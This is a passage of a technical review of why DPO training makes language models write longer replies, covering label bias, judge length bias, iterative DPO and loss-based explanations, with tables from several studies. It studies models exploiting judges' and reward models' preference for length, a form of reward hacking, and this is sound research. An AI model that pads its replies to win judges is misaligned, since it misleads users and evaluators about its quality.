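On average, chosen replies were 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the models' replies averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and some were far longer than the training replies. The models' replies got longer as beta fell. Even if their lengths varied twice as much as those in the dialogue data, the standard error of an average over 256 replies would be only about 9 tokens, so chance cannot explain the doubling. The 512-token limit can only have lowered the averages.

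In one published example, a user who is moving house asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answers "No." The model trained with DPO at beta 0.1 writes about 120 words, including a suggestion to buy a driver's manual and a closing remark about plastic packaging. Park and colleagues picked their examples to show ordinary DPO at a disadvantage, so this one is not typical.

They also followed a dialogue run at beta 0.1 through two passes over the data. Within the first tenth of a pass, the replies became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the chosen replies in the dataset, and the model's win rate peaked at the same point. Length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the run, but the win rate did not improve again.

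Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with DPO quickly learns to write longer replies, which GPT-4 tends to favour, and then fails to learn subtler features of a good reply. A second run, with a length penalty in the loss, supports this. Its win rate rose steadily and ended higher than the ordinary run's, with replies about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

The judge's bias cannot be the whole explanation, though. If GPT-4 simply rewarded length, the ordinary run's win rate should have kept rising as its replies grew. Either GPT-4's preference for length levels off, or a decline in quality cancelled it out, and the win rate alone is not enough to tell which. The peak's position is also approximate, because a win rate from 256 comparisons has a 90% margin of error of about five points.

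### Why beta is a blunt control of length

Replies get longer as beta falls, but Park and colleagues found only a weak relationship between length and distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. Raising beta may therefore not be a reliable way for developers to shorten replies.

The clearest evidence comes from the models trained with the length penalty. At lower betas, these wrote replies about as long as those of the ordinary model at beta 0.5, but they were further from the reference and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. (The paper gives the lower betas as 0.05 and 0.01 here, but elsewhere it lists only 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05.) Raising beta to 0.5 therefore kept replies short but also removed much of the improvement in quality.

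A policy can write much longer replies than the reference model while its KL divergence from that model stays small. Suppose the policy writes only the longest tenth of the replies that the reference model would write, in the same proportions. Each of these replies becomes ten times as probable, so every log-ratio is ln(10) and the KL divergence is about 2.3. A policy that rewords its replies without changing their length can have a much larger divergence.

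At beta 0.1, the penalty for moving to the longest tenth of replies is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23, so the move is worthwhile if their average reward is at least 0.23 higher than the average for all replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a preference rate of only 56%. At beta 0.5, the penalty is 1.15, which corresponds to 76%. The higher beta rules out the move for a slight preference, but it also rules out any improvement in content that needs the same KL divergence for the same gain in reward.

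### Length over repeated rounds

Iterative DPO can increase length much more than a single round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote new replies before each of three rounds, and a reward model ranked them. The starting model's replies averaged 1,376 characters on AlpacaEval 2. The first round used ordinary DPO and raised the average to 2,058.

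When the next two rounds also used ordinary DPO, the average response length reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times GPT-4's 2,000 and four times the starting length. With a length penalty in those rounds, the averages were 1,938 and 2,045 characters.

The longer replies scored well with the judge until the win rate was adjusted for length. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, the raw win rate was 57.6% and the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 12%, which is actually the difference between the two.) The model trained with the penalty scored about 50% on both. A developer using only the raw win rate would have chosen the ordinary DPO model, with its 5,600-character replies.

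Scores from the reward model could also improve without greater length. Before the first, second and third rounds of the penalised version, the model's replies had average rewards of −6.57, −5.28 and −4.31. The first improvement coincided with the jump in length from 1,376 to 2,058 characters. The second was about three-quarters as large, although the average length on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly during that round.

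Two effects could make length grow faster over several rounds. Iterative DPO usually uses the latest policy as the reference in each round, which acts much like lowering beta. The replies labelled for the next round also get longer, because they come from a model that has learned to write longer ones. Extra passes over the first round's pairs brought no significant gains, so the higher raw win rates in later rounds probably depended on the new replies.

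### Larger and more recent models

Park and colleagues trained small, old models, but later work has found the same effect in others. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all wrote longer replies after DPO. Their win rates rose both on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, a version of the test that compares replies of similar length, but were higher on AlpacaEval. The models had improved, but their longer replies made the improvement look bigger than it was.

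In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) adapted a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, for use in Russian. They tested it on a Russian version of Arena-Hard and on requests from their company's applications. The lengths they report are in tokens, and the scores are win rates against a baseline.

| Training | Russian Arena-Hard, score | Russian Arena-Hard, length | Company requests, score | Company requests, length |
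|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 1,116 | 52.2 | 221 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.9 | 1,388 | 54.8 | 308 |
| After DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 | 57.4 | 384 |
| Reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 86.0 | 1,220 | 58.3 | 320 |

In Tsymboi and colleagues' experiments, DPO made replies 49% longer than the SFT model's on the Russian Arena-Hard and 25% longer on the company's requests. They say that DPO nearly doubled reply length on the Russian Arena-Hard, but supervised fine-tuning had already lengthened replies by 24% there and by 39% on the company's requests. Comparing a DPO model with the original chat model can therefore overstate DPO's effect on length.

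The last row shows that the extra length was unnecessary. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty scored slightly higher than DPO on both tests, and its replies were 41% shorter on the Russian Arena-Hard. Favouring shorter chosen replies in the DPO data reduced the average on that test only from 2,064 to 2,010 tokens.

In the same project, Tsymboi and colleagues also used DPO to teach a model to follow explicit constraints, such as a required format or a length limit. DPO made replies about 1.5 times as long but did not improve the model's ability to follow the constraints. This is one of the clearest cases of longer replies that were no better, because programs can check many such constraints without relying on a judge that may favour long answers.

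Longer replies can help on other tasks, up to a point. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO for teaching a model new facts. It tests the method with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. At its best point in training, the model wrote about 200 words per question, recalling the text before choosing an option. On 443 questions that only this model got right, the recalled material usually contained the answer.

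Further training made the replies too long. The model would give its answer and then repeat a sentence until it reached the length limit, which cut off 14% of replies at the final checkpoint. Only 79.8% of the truncated replies followed the required answer format, compared with 95.6% of the others. An increase in average length can therefore reflect useful reasoning in some replies and a failure to stop in others.

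### Models that write less after DPO

DPO does not always lengthen replies. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues, who proposed AttentionPO, reported the number of tokens in replies to Arena-Hard. The table gives their token counts and win rates for the two Llama 3 8B starting points. R-DPO is DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty.

| Method | From SFT model, tokens | From SFT model, win rate | From Instruct model, tokens | From Instruct model, win rate |
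|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,254 | 9.9% | 580 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 921 | 38.5% | 533 | 54.0% |
| R-DPO | 731 | 28.7% | 524 | 55.0% |
| IPO | 675 | 34.6% | 546 | 50.5% |
| SimPO | 796 | 47.0% | 505 | 54.9% |
| ORPO | 594 | 17.3% | 540 | 44.6% |
| CPO | 1,588 | 36.0% | 631 | 52.1% |

DPO made replies 27% shorter when training started from the SFT model and 8% shorter when it started from the Instruct model. Win rates still rose sharply, so the judge's preference for long answers cannot explain these gains. Only CPO made replies longer from both starting points. It compares summed log-probabilities without a reference model, as does the loss that produced the longest replies in Liu and colleagues' work.

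The DPO models come from Meng and colleagues (2024), but a separate set of training runs supports the result for the Instruct model. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and beta. They used 59,876 training pairs, the same number as in the set that Meng and colleagues built from the model's own replies.

In the best DPO results, replies on Arena-Hard shortened from 589 to 525 tokens, while the win rate rose from 26.3% to 42.9%. This win rate is not adjusted for length, so choosing the best run would not have favoured short replies. On AlpacaEval 2, the average length hardly changed, from 1,976 to 1,933 characters, and the raw win rate rose from 28.8% to 44.5%.

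Low betas did not inflate scores here either. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues tested values from 0.005 to 0.1 for both DPO and their own variant. In 31 of the 32 runs, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was at least as high as the raw win rate, so at most one of the 16 DPO runs can have gained from writing more than the baseline. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a beta of 0.05 was low enough to produce very long replies.

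### Data, starting length and test

The training data differ between these cases. In the pairs for the Instruct model, chosen replies averaged 357 tokens and rejected ones 366, and the model's replies became slightly shorter. In the datasets that Park and colleagues used, the chosen replies were longer than the rejected ones, and the trained models' replies became longer.

The UltraFeedback pairs for the SFT model do not fit this pattern. The chosen replies averaged 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. This 14% difference is larger than the difference in either of the datasets that doubled the length of Pythia's replies, yet the Llama model's replies to Arena-Hard became 27% shorter. Liu and colleagues' mistral-7b wrote much longer replies after training on the same kind of pairs, although its SFT model had learned from the same example dialogues. Park and colleagues used UltraFeedback to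 train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and its average reply on MT-Bench grew only from 252 to 276 tokens, or 9%.

The starting length may account for part of the contrast. The SFT model's average of 1,254 tokens is high for Arena-Hard, where the Instruct model averaged 580 and several methods brought the SFT model down to between 500 and 700. Huang and colleagues cut replies off at 2,048 tokens and always took the most likely next token, which can leave a weak model repeating itself. If a normal reply has 550 tokens and one that fails to stop has 2,048, then 47% of replies would have failed to stop before DPO, and 25% after it, when the average was 921.

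These shares are only an illustration, because the published figures are averages. They show how DPO could shorten the average reply by teaching a model to finish its replies, even if it also made the ordinary ones longer. But replies that are long before DPO do not always get shorter. The Qwen model's average on the Russian Arena-Hard rose from 1,388 tokens before DPO to 2,064 afterwards.

The change in length also depends on the test prompts. After DPO, the same Qwen model's replies were 49% longer on one test and 25% longer on the other, and the retrained Instruct model's were 11% shorter on Arena-Hard and 2% shorter on AlpacaEval 2. A single percentage for DPO's effect on length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test and the starting model.

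Most of these comparisons change several things at once. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests the effect of the labels more closely by comparing DPO on labels from GPT-4o with DPO on labels from a simple rule that prefers the larger model's reply. GPT-4o relabelled the replies from the same project, and the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per reply on AlpacaEval 2. The source of the labels can therefore change how much a model writes, even when the training method is the same.

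## The case that preference labels cause the lengthening

The simplest explanation for longer replies is that the people and models labelling preference pairs favour them. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes chosen replies from rejected ones. If chosen replies tend to be longer, a policy can fit some of the labels by writing more.

The obvious objection is that the length difference between chosen and rejected replies seems too small to double the length of a model's replies. In the data that Park and colleagues used, chosen replies were on average only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 2.7 tokens longer in the summaries. Reply lengths in the dialogues have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so the 3.9-token gap is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

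### How a gap of four tokens can double a reply

As the two-reply example showed, DPO's optimum amplifies the preference in the labels. It multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the long reply by the odds in the labels raised to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so labels that favour the long reply 55% of the time multiply the reference model's odds by about 7.4.

The same reasoning applies to a gap in average length. Suppose that the reward rises by a small amount a with every extra token, and that the reference model wrote both replies in each pair. If the replies differ by D tokens, the longer one wins with probability σ(aD), or about 1/2 + aD/4. On average, the chosen reply is then longer by aD²/2. For two independent replies, D² averages twice the variance of reply length, v, so

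average length of chosen replies − average length of rejected replies ≈ a · v

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a reply of T tokens by exp(aT/β). If lengths follow a normal distribution, this raises their average by a · v/β. The variance drops out of the comparison, which leaves

increase in the policy's average length ≈ (gap in the data) / β

| Beta | Dialogues, gap of 3.9 tokens | Summaries, gap of 2.7 tokens |
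|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 tokens longer (10%) | 5 tokens longer (15%) |
| 0.1 | 39 tokens longer (50%) | 27 tokens longer (74%) |
| 0.05 | 78 tokens longer (100%) | 54 tokens longer (148%) |

These increases are of the same order as the doubling that Park and colleagues observed and, like the observed increases, they grow as beta falls. Dialogue lengths have a longer tail than a normal distribution. An exponential distribution fits their mean, median and spread quite well, and under that distribution the same gap would double the average length at beta 0.1.

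The formula predicts poorly in other cases. Chosen replies in the UltraFeedback pairs are 34 tokens longer than rejected ones, so at a beta of 0.01 the formula predicts an increase of 3,400 tokens, but Liu and colleagues' mistral-7b gained about 150. Training usually stops far short of the optimum, and a preference for length probably levels off as replies get longer. The calculation therefore answers the objection about size, but it doesn't prove that the labels caused the lengthening in any particular run.

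### Length in earlier reward models

Researchers had traced longer replies to preference data before anyone studied the problem in DPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack uses votes on a technical question-and-answer site, and RLCD has dialogues with automatically generated preferences. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among several replies to the same prompt. The last two columns give win rates against the SFT model under a simulated judge built from OpenAI models.

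| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer reply is preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% |

The labels favoured length only modestly, but the scores from reward models trained on them correlated closely with length. By comparing replies of similar length before and after RLHF, Singhal and colleagues found that longer replies accounted for 98% of the improvement in reward on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

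Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a reply came to a target length. The resulting models did about as well with the simulated judge as those trained on the learned reward. Length alone does not explain this result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT replies gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on the length reward gave shorter replies, averaging 118 tokens, and a win rate of 56%. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

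To see why a slight imbalance has such a strong effect, they tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair. Confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, which means the models learned little from them. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer reply, including in most of the cases they got badly wrong. Length appears to be an easy pattern to learn in data that the models otherwise learn little from.

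In the most direct test of the labels, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by removing pairs until chosen replies were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, by similar amounts. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's replies then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. The evidence from the other datasets was weaker. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62 and replies still grew to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely more accurate than chance.

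These experiments used RLHF, but DPO fits the same kind of pairs with the same Bradley–Terry model, so it could learn that easy pattern too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* provides more direct evidence about DPO, because changing only the source of the labels changed how much the trained model wrote.

### How strongly people and models favour longer replies

Preferences for length can be much stronger than those in Park and colleagues' data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowd workers and experts judged 10,461 pairs of replies. Replies with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other reply in the pair won 73% of the judgements that were not ties. These are odds of 2.7 to 1, which DPO's optimum at beta 0.1 would turn into a factor of about 20,000. The size of the difference hardly mattered, since replies at least three times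 as long won about 74%.

Models used as judges often favour length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such models with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. Ten of the models chose the longer reply more often than the annotators did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and three places better in six-turn conversations.

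Longer answers in such comparisons may also contain more content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate length from content by having a language model make replies to 100 questions wordier while keeping the content the same. Reward models and model judges preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Three people also judged each pair, and the model judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness. The separation was imperfect, since the published example of a wordier reply also adds facts, such as how many minutes to exercise each day.

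The size of the preference for longer answers depends on the task. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about software code, length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between length and a model judge's scores. In that study, GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but did not score higher. Both tasks call for specific technical answers, so length may influence the judge less.

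### When the longer reply is better

A preference for longer replies is reasonable when those replies are better. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, because a longer reply can be more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) makes the same point about judges of answers to questions about images, where more informative answers are usually longer. Training a model to ignore length completely could produce replies that leave out what the reader needs.

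*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures a judge's length bias as its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time on the first kind of pair and 60% on the second has a bias of 20 points. This method requires knowing which answer is better without relying on the judge. Most preference datasets cannot be checked this way, because their labels are the only evidence of quality.

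### Why more votes cannot settle it

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone can never show how much of a shared preference for length is bias. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each annotator k a bias θ_k towards long replies:

P(annotator k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) + θ_k · δ₁ − r(x,y₂) − θ_k · δ₂ )

Here δ is 1 for a long reply and 0 otherwise, and r is the reply's actual quality. In the MultiPref analysis, a reply counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other reply in its pair. Adding any number c to the quality of every long reply and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the formula.

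Suppose one annotator chooses the longer of two otherwise equally good replies 80% of the time, and another chooses it 60% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are about 1.39 and 0.41, so the first annotator's bias toward length is 0.98 higher. But the votes fit equally well whether length adds 0.41 to a reply's value and the second annotator is unbiased, or length adds nothing and both annotators are biased. More votes would make the estimates of both preferences more precise, but would not distinguish between these explanations.

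The votes determine how much annotators differ in their bias toward length, provided that all the annotators are linked, directly or through others, by having judged the same comparisons of long and short replies. If each annotator's bias is the same on every prompt, the votes can also show that length is worth more on some prompts than on others. They leave only the overall level of bias undetermined.

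That level strongly affects the trained policy, because moving c from bias into quality multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing the long version of a reply by e^(c/β). With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Two explanations that predict every vote equally well can therefore lead to very different policies. Ordinary DPO in effect sets every θ_k to zero, so it treats the whole shared preference as quality.

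Something other than the votes has to set the acceptable length. By default, Ferrara and colleagues keep the reference model's rate of long replies. The reference model then also serves as the standard for length, so any length bias it already has remains. For example, Tsymboi and colleagues' SFT model already wrote longer replies than the original Qwen model, and a method that used the SFT model as its standard would be meant to keep that increase.

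The loss does not enforce this default either. The policy starts equal to the reference and every bias starts at zero, but the biases have a much higher learning rate, so they tend to absorb the shared preference first. They absorbed only part of it, and the method removed about half of the length that DPO added.

A developer could set a target instead, though this is easier for some attributes than for others. A model asked to sign its answers could reasonably use women's and men's names equally often, but there is no comparable fair rate for long replies. A developer could also set the level using judgements from annotators known to be unbiased, but someone would first have to establish that those annotators value length correctly.

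### A judge with the same preference

If the judge in an evaluation favours length as much as the annotators did, a policy that has learned to write more will appear to have improved. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate GPT-4 gave each model had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its replies. Bias, better content or both could explain this correlation, and the win rates alone are not enough to tell which.

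Ferrara and colleagues used a reward model to score seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including the reference. The scores rose almost exactly in order of reply length, from 4.9 for the reference, at 310 tokens, to 6.7 for the version with the longest replies, at 383. The researchers conclude that they cannot separate the quality of these models from the length of their replies. The reward model was not scoring length alone, because the scores for their seven versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not follow reply length once training had begun.

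Length-controlled win rates reduce this problem but do not solve it. They use a regression to estimate how verdicts change with length, but the regression cannot separate a judge's preference for length itself from a preference for the extra content in a longer reply. Setting the length term to zero can therefore remove an advantage the reply earned through its content, as well as the bias towards length.

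### What the labels leave unexplained

If the labels alone determined what DPO amplifies, two features that annotators favour equally should become more common to a similar degree. In MultiPref, annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO at beta 0.1 lengthened the 0.5-billion-parameter model's replies by 96 tokens, or a third. The share of replies with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that the two replies being compared differed in formatting in only 26% of the judgements, and in length in 59%.

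The results from RLHF show a similar mismatch. Of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer replies and produced the largest increase in length. (The small increase on Stack is less informative, because the SFT model's replies were already close to the length limit.)

Park and colleagues also found little or no relationship between DPO's implicit reward and length on replies from the preference dataset. On replies that the trained policy wrote, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward. They interpret this as a bias that appears when the model moves beyond its training data. But some relationship would arise even if the labels did not favour length. At each position in a reply that the policy writes, the expected log-ratio of the next token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow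 with every token.

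## The case that the loss causes the lengthening

On MultiPref, annotators favoured length and Markdown about equally, but DPO mainly increased length, so the labels may not be the only cause of longer replies. Some researchers attribute the lengthening to the DPO loss. The loss sums log-ratios over every token, can make the end-of-sequence token less likely, and produces an implicit reward that may be unreliable on replies unlike those in the training data.

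If the loss itself caused the lengthening, DPO would lengthen replies even when the labels did not favour length. Few experiments test this directly. Most of the evidence is from 2024 and covers models with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters.

### A sum with more terms

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) accept that biased labels contribute to long replies, but argue that DPO also has a built-in dependence on length. They say that if the chosen reply is much longer, the extra log-ratios in its sum make the margin too large for the difference in quality. If the chosen reply is shorter, the margin is too small, even when that reply is clearly better. DPO would then favour long, plausible replies over short, sound ones.

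Suppose the policy's average log-ratio is 0.02 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable than under the reference model. At beta 0.1, a 400-token reply has an implicit reward of 0.8 and a 200-token reply has 0.4. The margin is +0.4 if labellers chose the longer reply and −0.4 if they rejected it, even though both replies have the same average log-ratio per token.

Lu and colleagues conclude that replies get longer because pairs with inflated margins contribute more to the gradient. But a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−margin), which falls as the margin grows. The table shows how length affects both the weight and the number of tokens.

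| | Longer reply chosen | Longer reply rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Weight of the pair | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tokens made more likely × weight | 400 × 0.40 = 160 | 200 × 0.60 = 120 |
| Tokens made less likely × weight | 200 × 0.40 = 80 | 400 × 0.60 = 240 |

The claim is partly right, because a long chosen reply contributes more token gradients than a short one, even with its lower weight (160 against 120). But the pair with the longer reply rejected has the larger total effect, 360 against 240, and it pushes the long reply down harder than the other pair pushes it up. Counting tokens also exaggerates the effect of length, because gradients from different tokens partly cancel. If they pointed in unrelated directions, twice as many tokens would produce a gradient only about 1.4 times as large.

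### Where the direction comes from

The same example shows what decides whether the log-ratio per token rises or falls. Let c be a log-ratio that every token shares, and let T⁺ and T⁻ be the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies. The margin is then β · c · (T⁺ − T⁻). At the start of training, c is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, so the slope of the average loss is

dL/dc = −(β/2) · average of (T⁺ − T⁻)

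Raising c lowers the loss only if the chosen replies are longer on average than the rejected ones. If they are shorter, training lowers c. If the two averages are equal, the sum initially has no effect on c.

Training also stops raising c once it matches the labels. If every pair has a 400-token reply and a 200-token reply, a log-ratio of 0.02 is stable when 60% of the labels favour the longer one. The net upward push, 0.6 × (160 − 80), and the net downward push, 0.4 × (240 − 120), are then both 48. If fewer than 60% of the labels favoured the longer reply, training would reduce the log-ratio.

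A real network cannot raise every token's probability equally, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. The calculation still suggests that summing over tokens gives DPO an easy way to learn a preference for length, and that the preference labels determine its direction. This fits Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 8B Instruct model, which wrote slightly less after training on pairs whose chosen replies were slightly shorter than the rejected ones.

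The argument about inflated margins also depends on log-ratios being positive. On training replies they are often negative, and Liu and colleagues found that DPO made most tokens slightly less likely. At −0.02 per token, every margin in the example changes sign. A longer chosen reply then has a margin of −0.4, so summation lowers the margins of the pairs it was supposed to favour. Whether the log-ratios are positive or negative, the sum alone does not imply longer output, because the log-ratio of an existing reply does not determine when the policy will end one of its own.

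Lu and colleagues regard this dependence on length as unique to DPO, because a reward model in RLHF gives the whole reply a single score. However, RLHF also lengthened replies in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, so replies can grow longer without a summed reward. A summed reward also does not always lengthen replies. When Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, Tulu 2 13B's average reply on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while Llama 3 8B Instruct's barely changed, from 421 to 422. They suggest that Llama's thorough earlier training had made its reply length stable.

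### Training on only longer or only shorter chosen replies

To demonstrate the bias, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the 61,000 in UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen reply was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each subset and on the full dataset, with both DPO and their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two replies.

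The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. It also gives the score on one of them, IFEval, which uses programs to check whether replies follow explicit instructions.

| Training pairs | DPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, average | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 49.69 | 37.17 | – | – |
| Chosen reply always longer | 50.99 | 37.89 | 50.75 | 38.01 |
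| Chosen reply always shorter | 40.59 | 6.00 | 49.73 | 33.93 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 43.76 | 52.81 | 44.12 |

DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen replies sharply lowered benchmark scores, with IFEval accounting for about two-thirds of the total drop across the five benchmarks. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to margins that were too small because the chosen replies had fewer tokens.

The labels could also explain the collapse. In this subset, a policy can fit every label by preferring the shorter reply, so it may have learned to write too little to complete the tasks. Reply lengths would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison uses implicit rewards and benchmark scores, which don't measure length.

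The comparison with SamPO is better evidence about the loss, because the pairs and labels stay the same. Changing the loss raised the average from 40.59 to 49.73, so summation probably contributed to the collapse. However, 49.73 is almost exactly the SFT model's score. SamPO may have helped the policy learn about quality from these pairs, or may only have stopped the policy from learning to be too brief.

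SamPO made no real difference on the pairs with longer chosen replies, averaging 50.75 against 50.99 for DPO, although it should have helped there if inflated margins did harm. Lu and colleagues blame inflated margins for the lower score on this subset than on the full dataset, but the score could also be lower because the subset has fewer than half as many pairs. The experiment therefore shows that summation can do harm when chosen replies are short, but not that it makes a model write longer replies.

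### Sensitivity to the less probable reply

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different argument that the loss favours length. They treat the DPO loss as a function of the probabilities of the two replies, and compare how steeply it changes with each:

|∂L/∂π(y⁺|x)| / |∂L/∂π(y⁻|x)| = π(y⁻|x) / π(y⁺|x)

By this measure, the loss is more sensitive to the less probable reply, which is usually the longer one. Liu, Bai and colleagues plot the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities against the replies' lengths, using UltraFeedback pairs under Llama 3 8B Instruct, and conclude that DPO is more sensitive to pairs with large differences in length.

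They infer that DPO mainly promotes the chosen reply when it is longer, and mainly suppresses the rejected reply when that one is longer. Suppressing a long rejected reply does not necessarily make the short chosen one more likely. On this account, the model learns to write long replies from pairs where the chosen reply is longer, but does not learn to write short ones from pairs where it is shorter.

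The formula is correct, but the conclusion about training does not follow from it. Training changes the network's parameters, which affect each probability by different amounts. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is

∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)

By the chain rule, this factor of π(y|x) multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the same probability. The ratio then cancels, leaving the same weight, β · σ(−margin), on the log-probability gradients of both replies. Lu and colleagues also give the gradient in this form.

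With an average log-probability of −1 per token, a chosen reply of 400 tokens and a rejected reply of 200 tokens give an uncancelled ratio of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. If this ratio were taken literally, the rejected reply would have effectively no influence on training. In the actual gradient, both replies start with a weight of β/2, and the longer one has more influence only because it has more tokens.

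Liu, Bai and colleagues also report that more capable models tend to be less sensitive to length during DPO. This could help explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct kept its reply length and Tulu 2 13B did not. But the loss formula is the same for every model, so it cannot be the only cause of a tendency that varies with the starting model.

### Later tokens change less

The example with a log-ratio of 0.02 assumed that all tokens contribute equally, but Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that they do not. Using 1,000 instructions, they estimated the KL divergence between an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO and its SFT checkpoint at each position in the reply. The divergence was high for the first tokens and then fell considerably.

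At a given position, this divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's next token. The extra tokens at the end of a long reply therefore add less to the sum than the same number at the beginning. If the log-ratio is 0.05 for each of the first 100 tokens and 0.005 for each later token, the totals are 5.5 for a 200-token reply and 6.5 for a 400-token reply. At beta 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1, compared with 0.4 when every token has a log-ratio of 0.02. The measurements cover the policy's own replies, and the pattern may differ on training replies.

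Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO after cutting off the end of every chosen and rejected reply. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Part of each reply kept | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.45% |
| All | 24.90% |
| First 50% | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
| First 33% | 23.51% |
| First 25% | 21.13% |

Training on only the first 40% of each reply produced the whole improvement in win rate, so the later tokens added little that the judge could detect. This makes it less likely that the extra tokens in long replies dominate what DPO learns. Win rates do not measure length, however, so they cannot be used to determine whether truncating the replies also changed how much the model wrote.

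Early tokens can also affect length. A reply that begins with "Here are ten steps" will usually be longer than one that begins with the answer. DPO could therefore make a model's replies longer by changing how they begin, with little change to how the model predicts later tokens.

### The decision to stop

The end-of-sequence token has a more direct effect on length. Liu and colleagues found that DPO reduced this token's log-probability in mistral-7b more than that of any other token occurring at least 100 times in held-out UltraFeedback replies. The reduction was larger at lower betas, which also generally produced longer replies.

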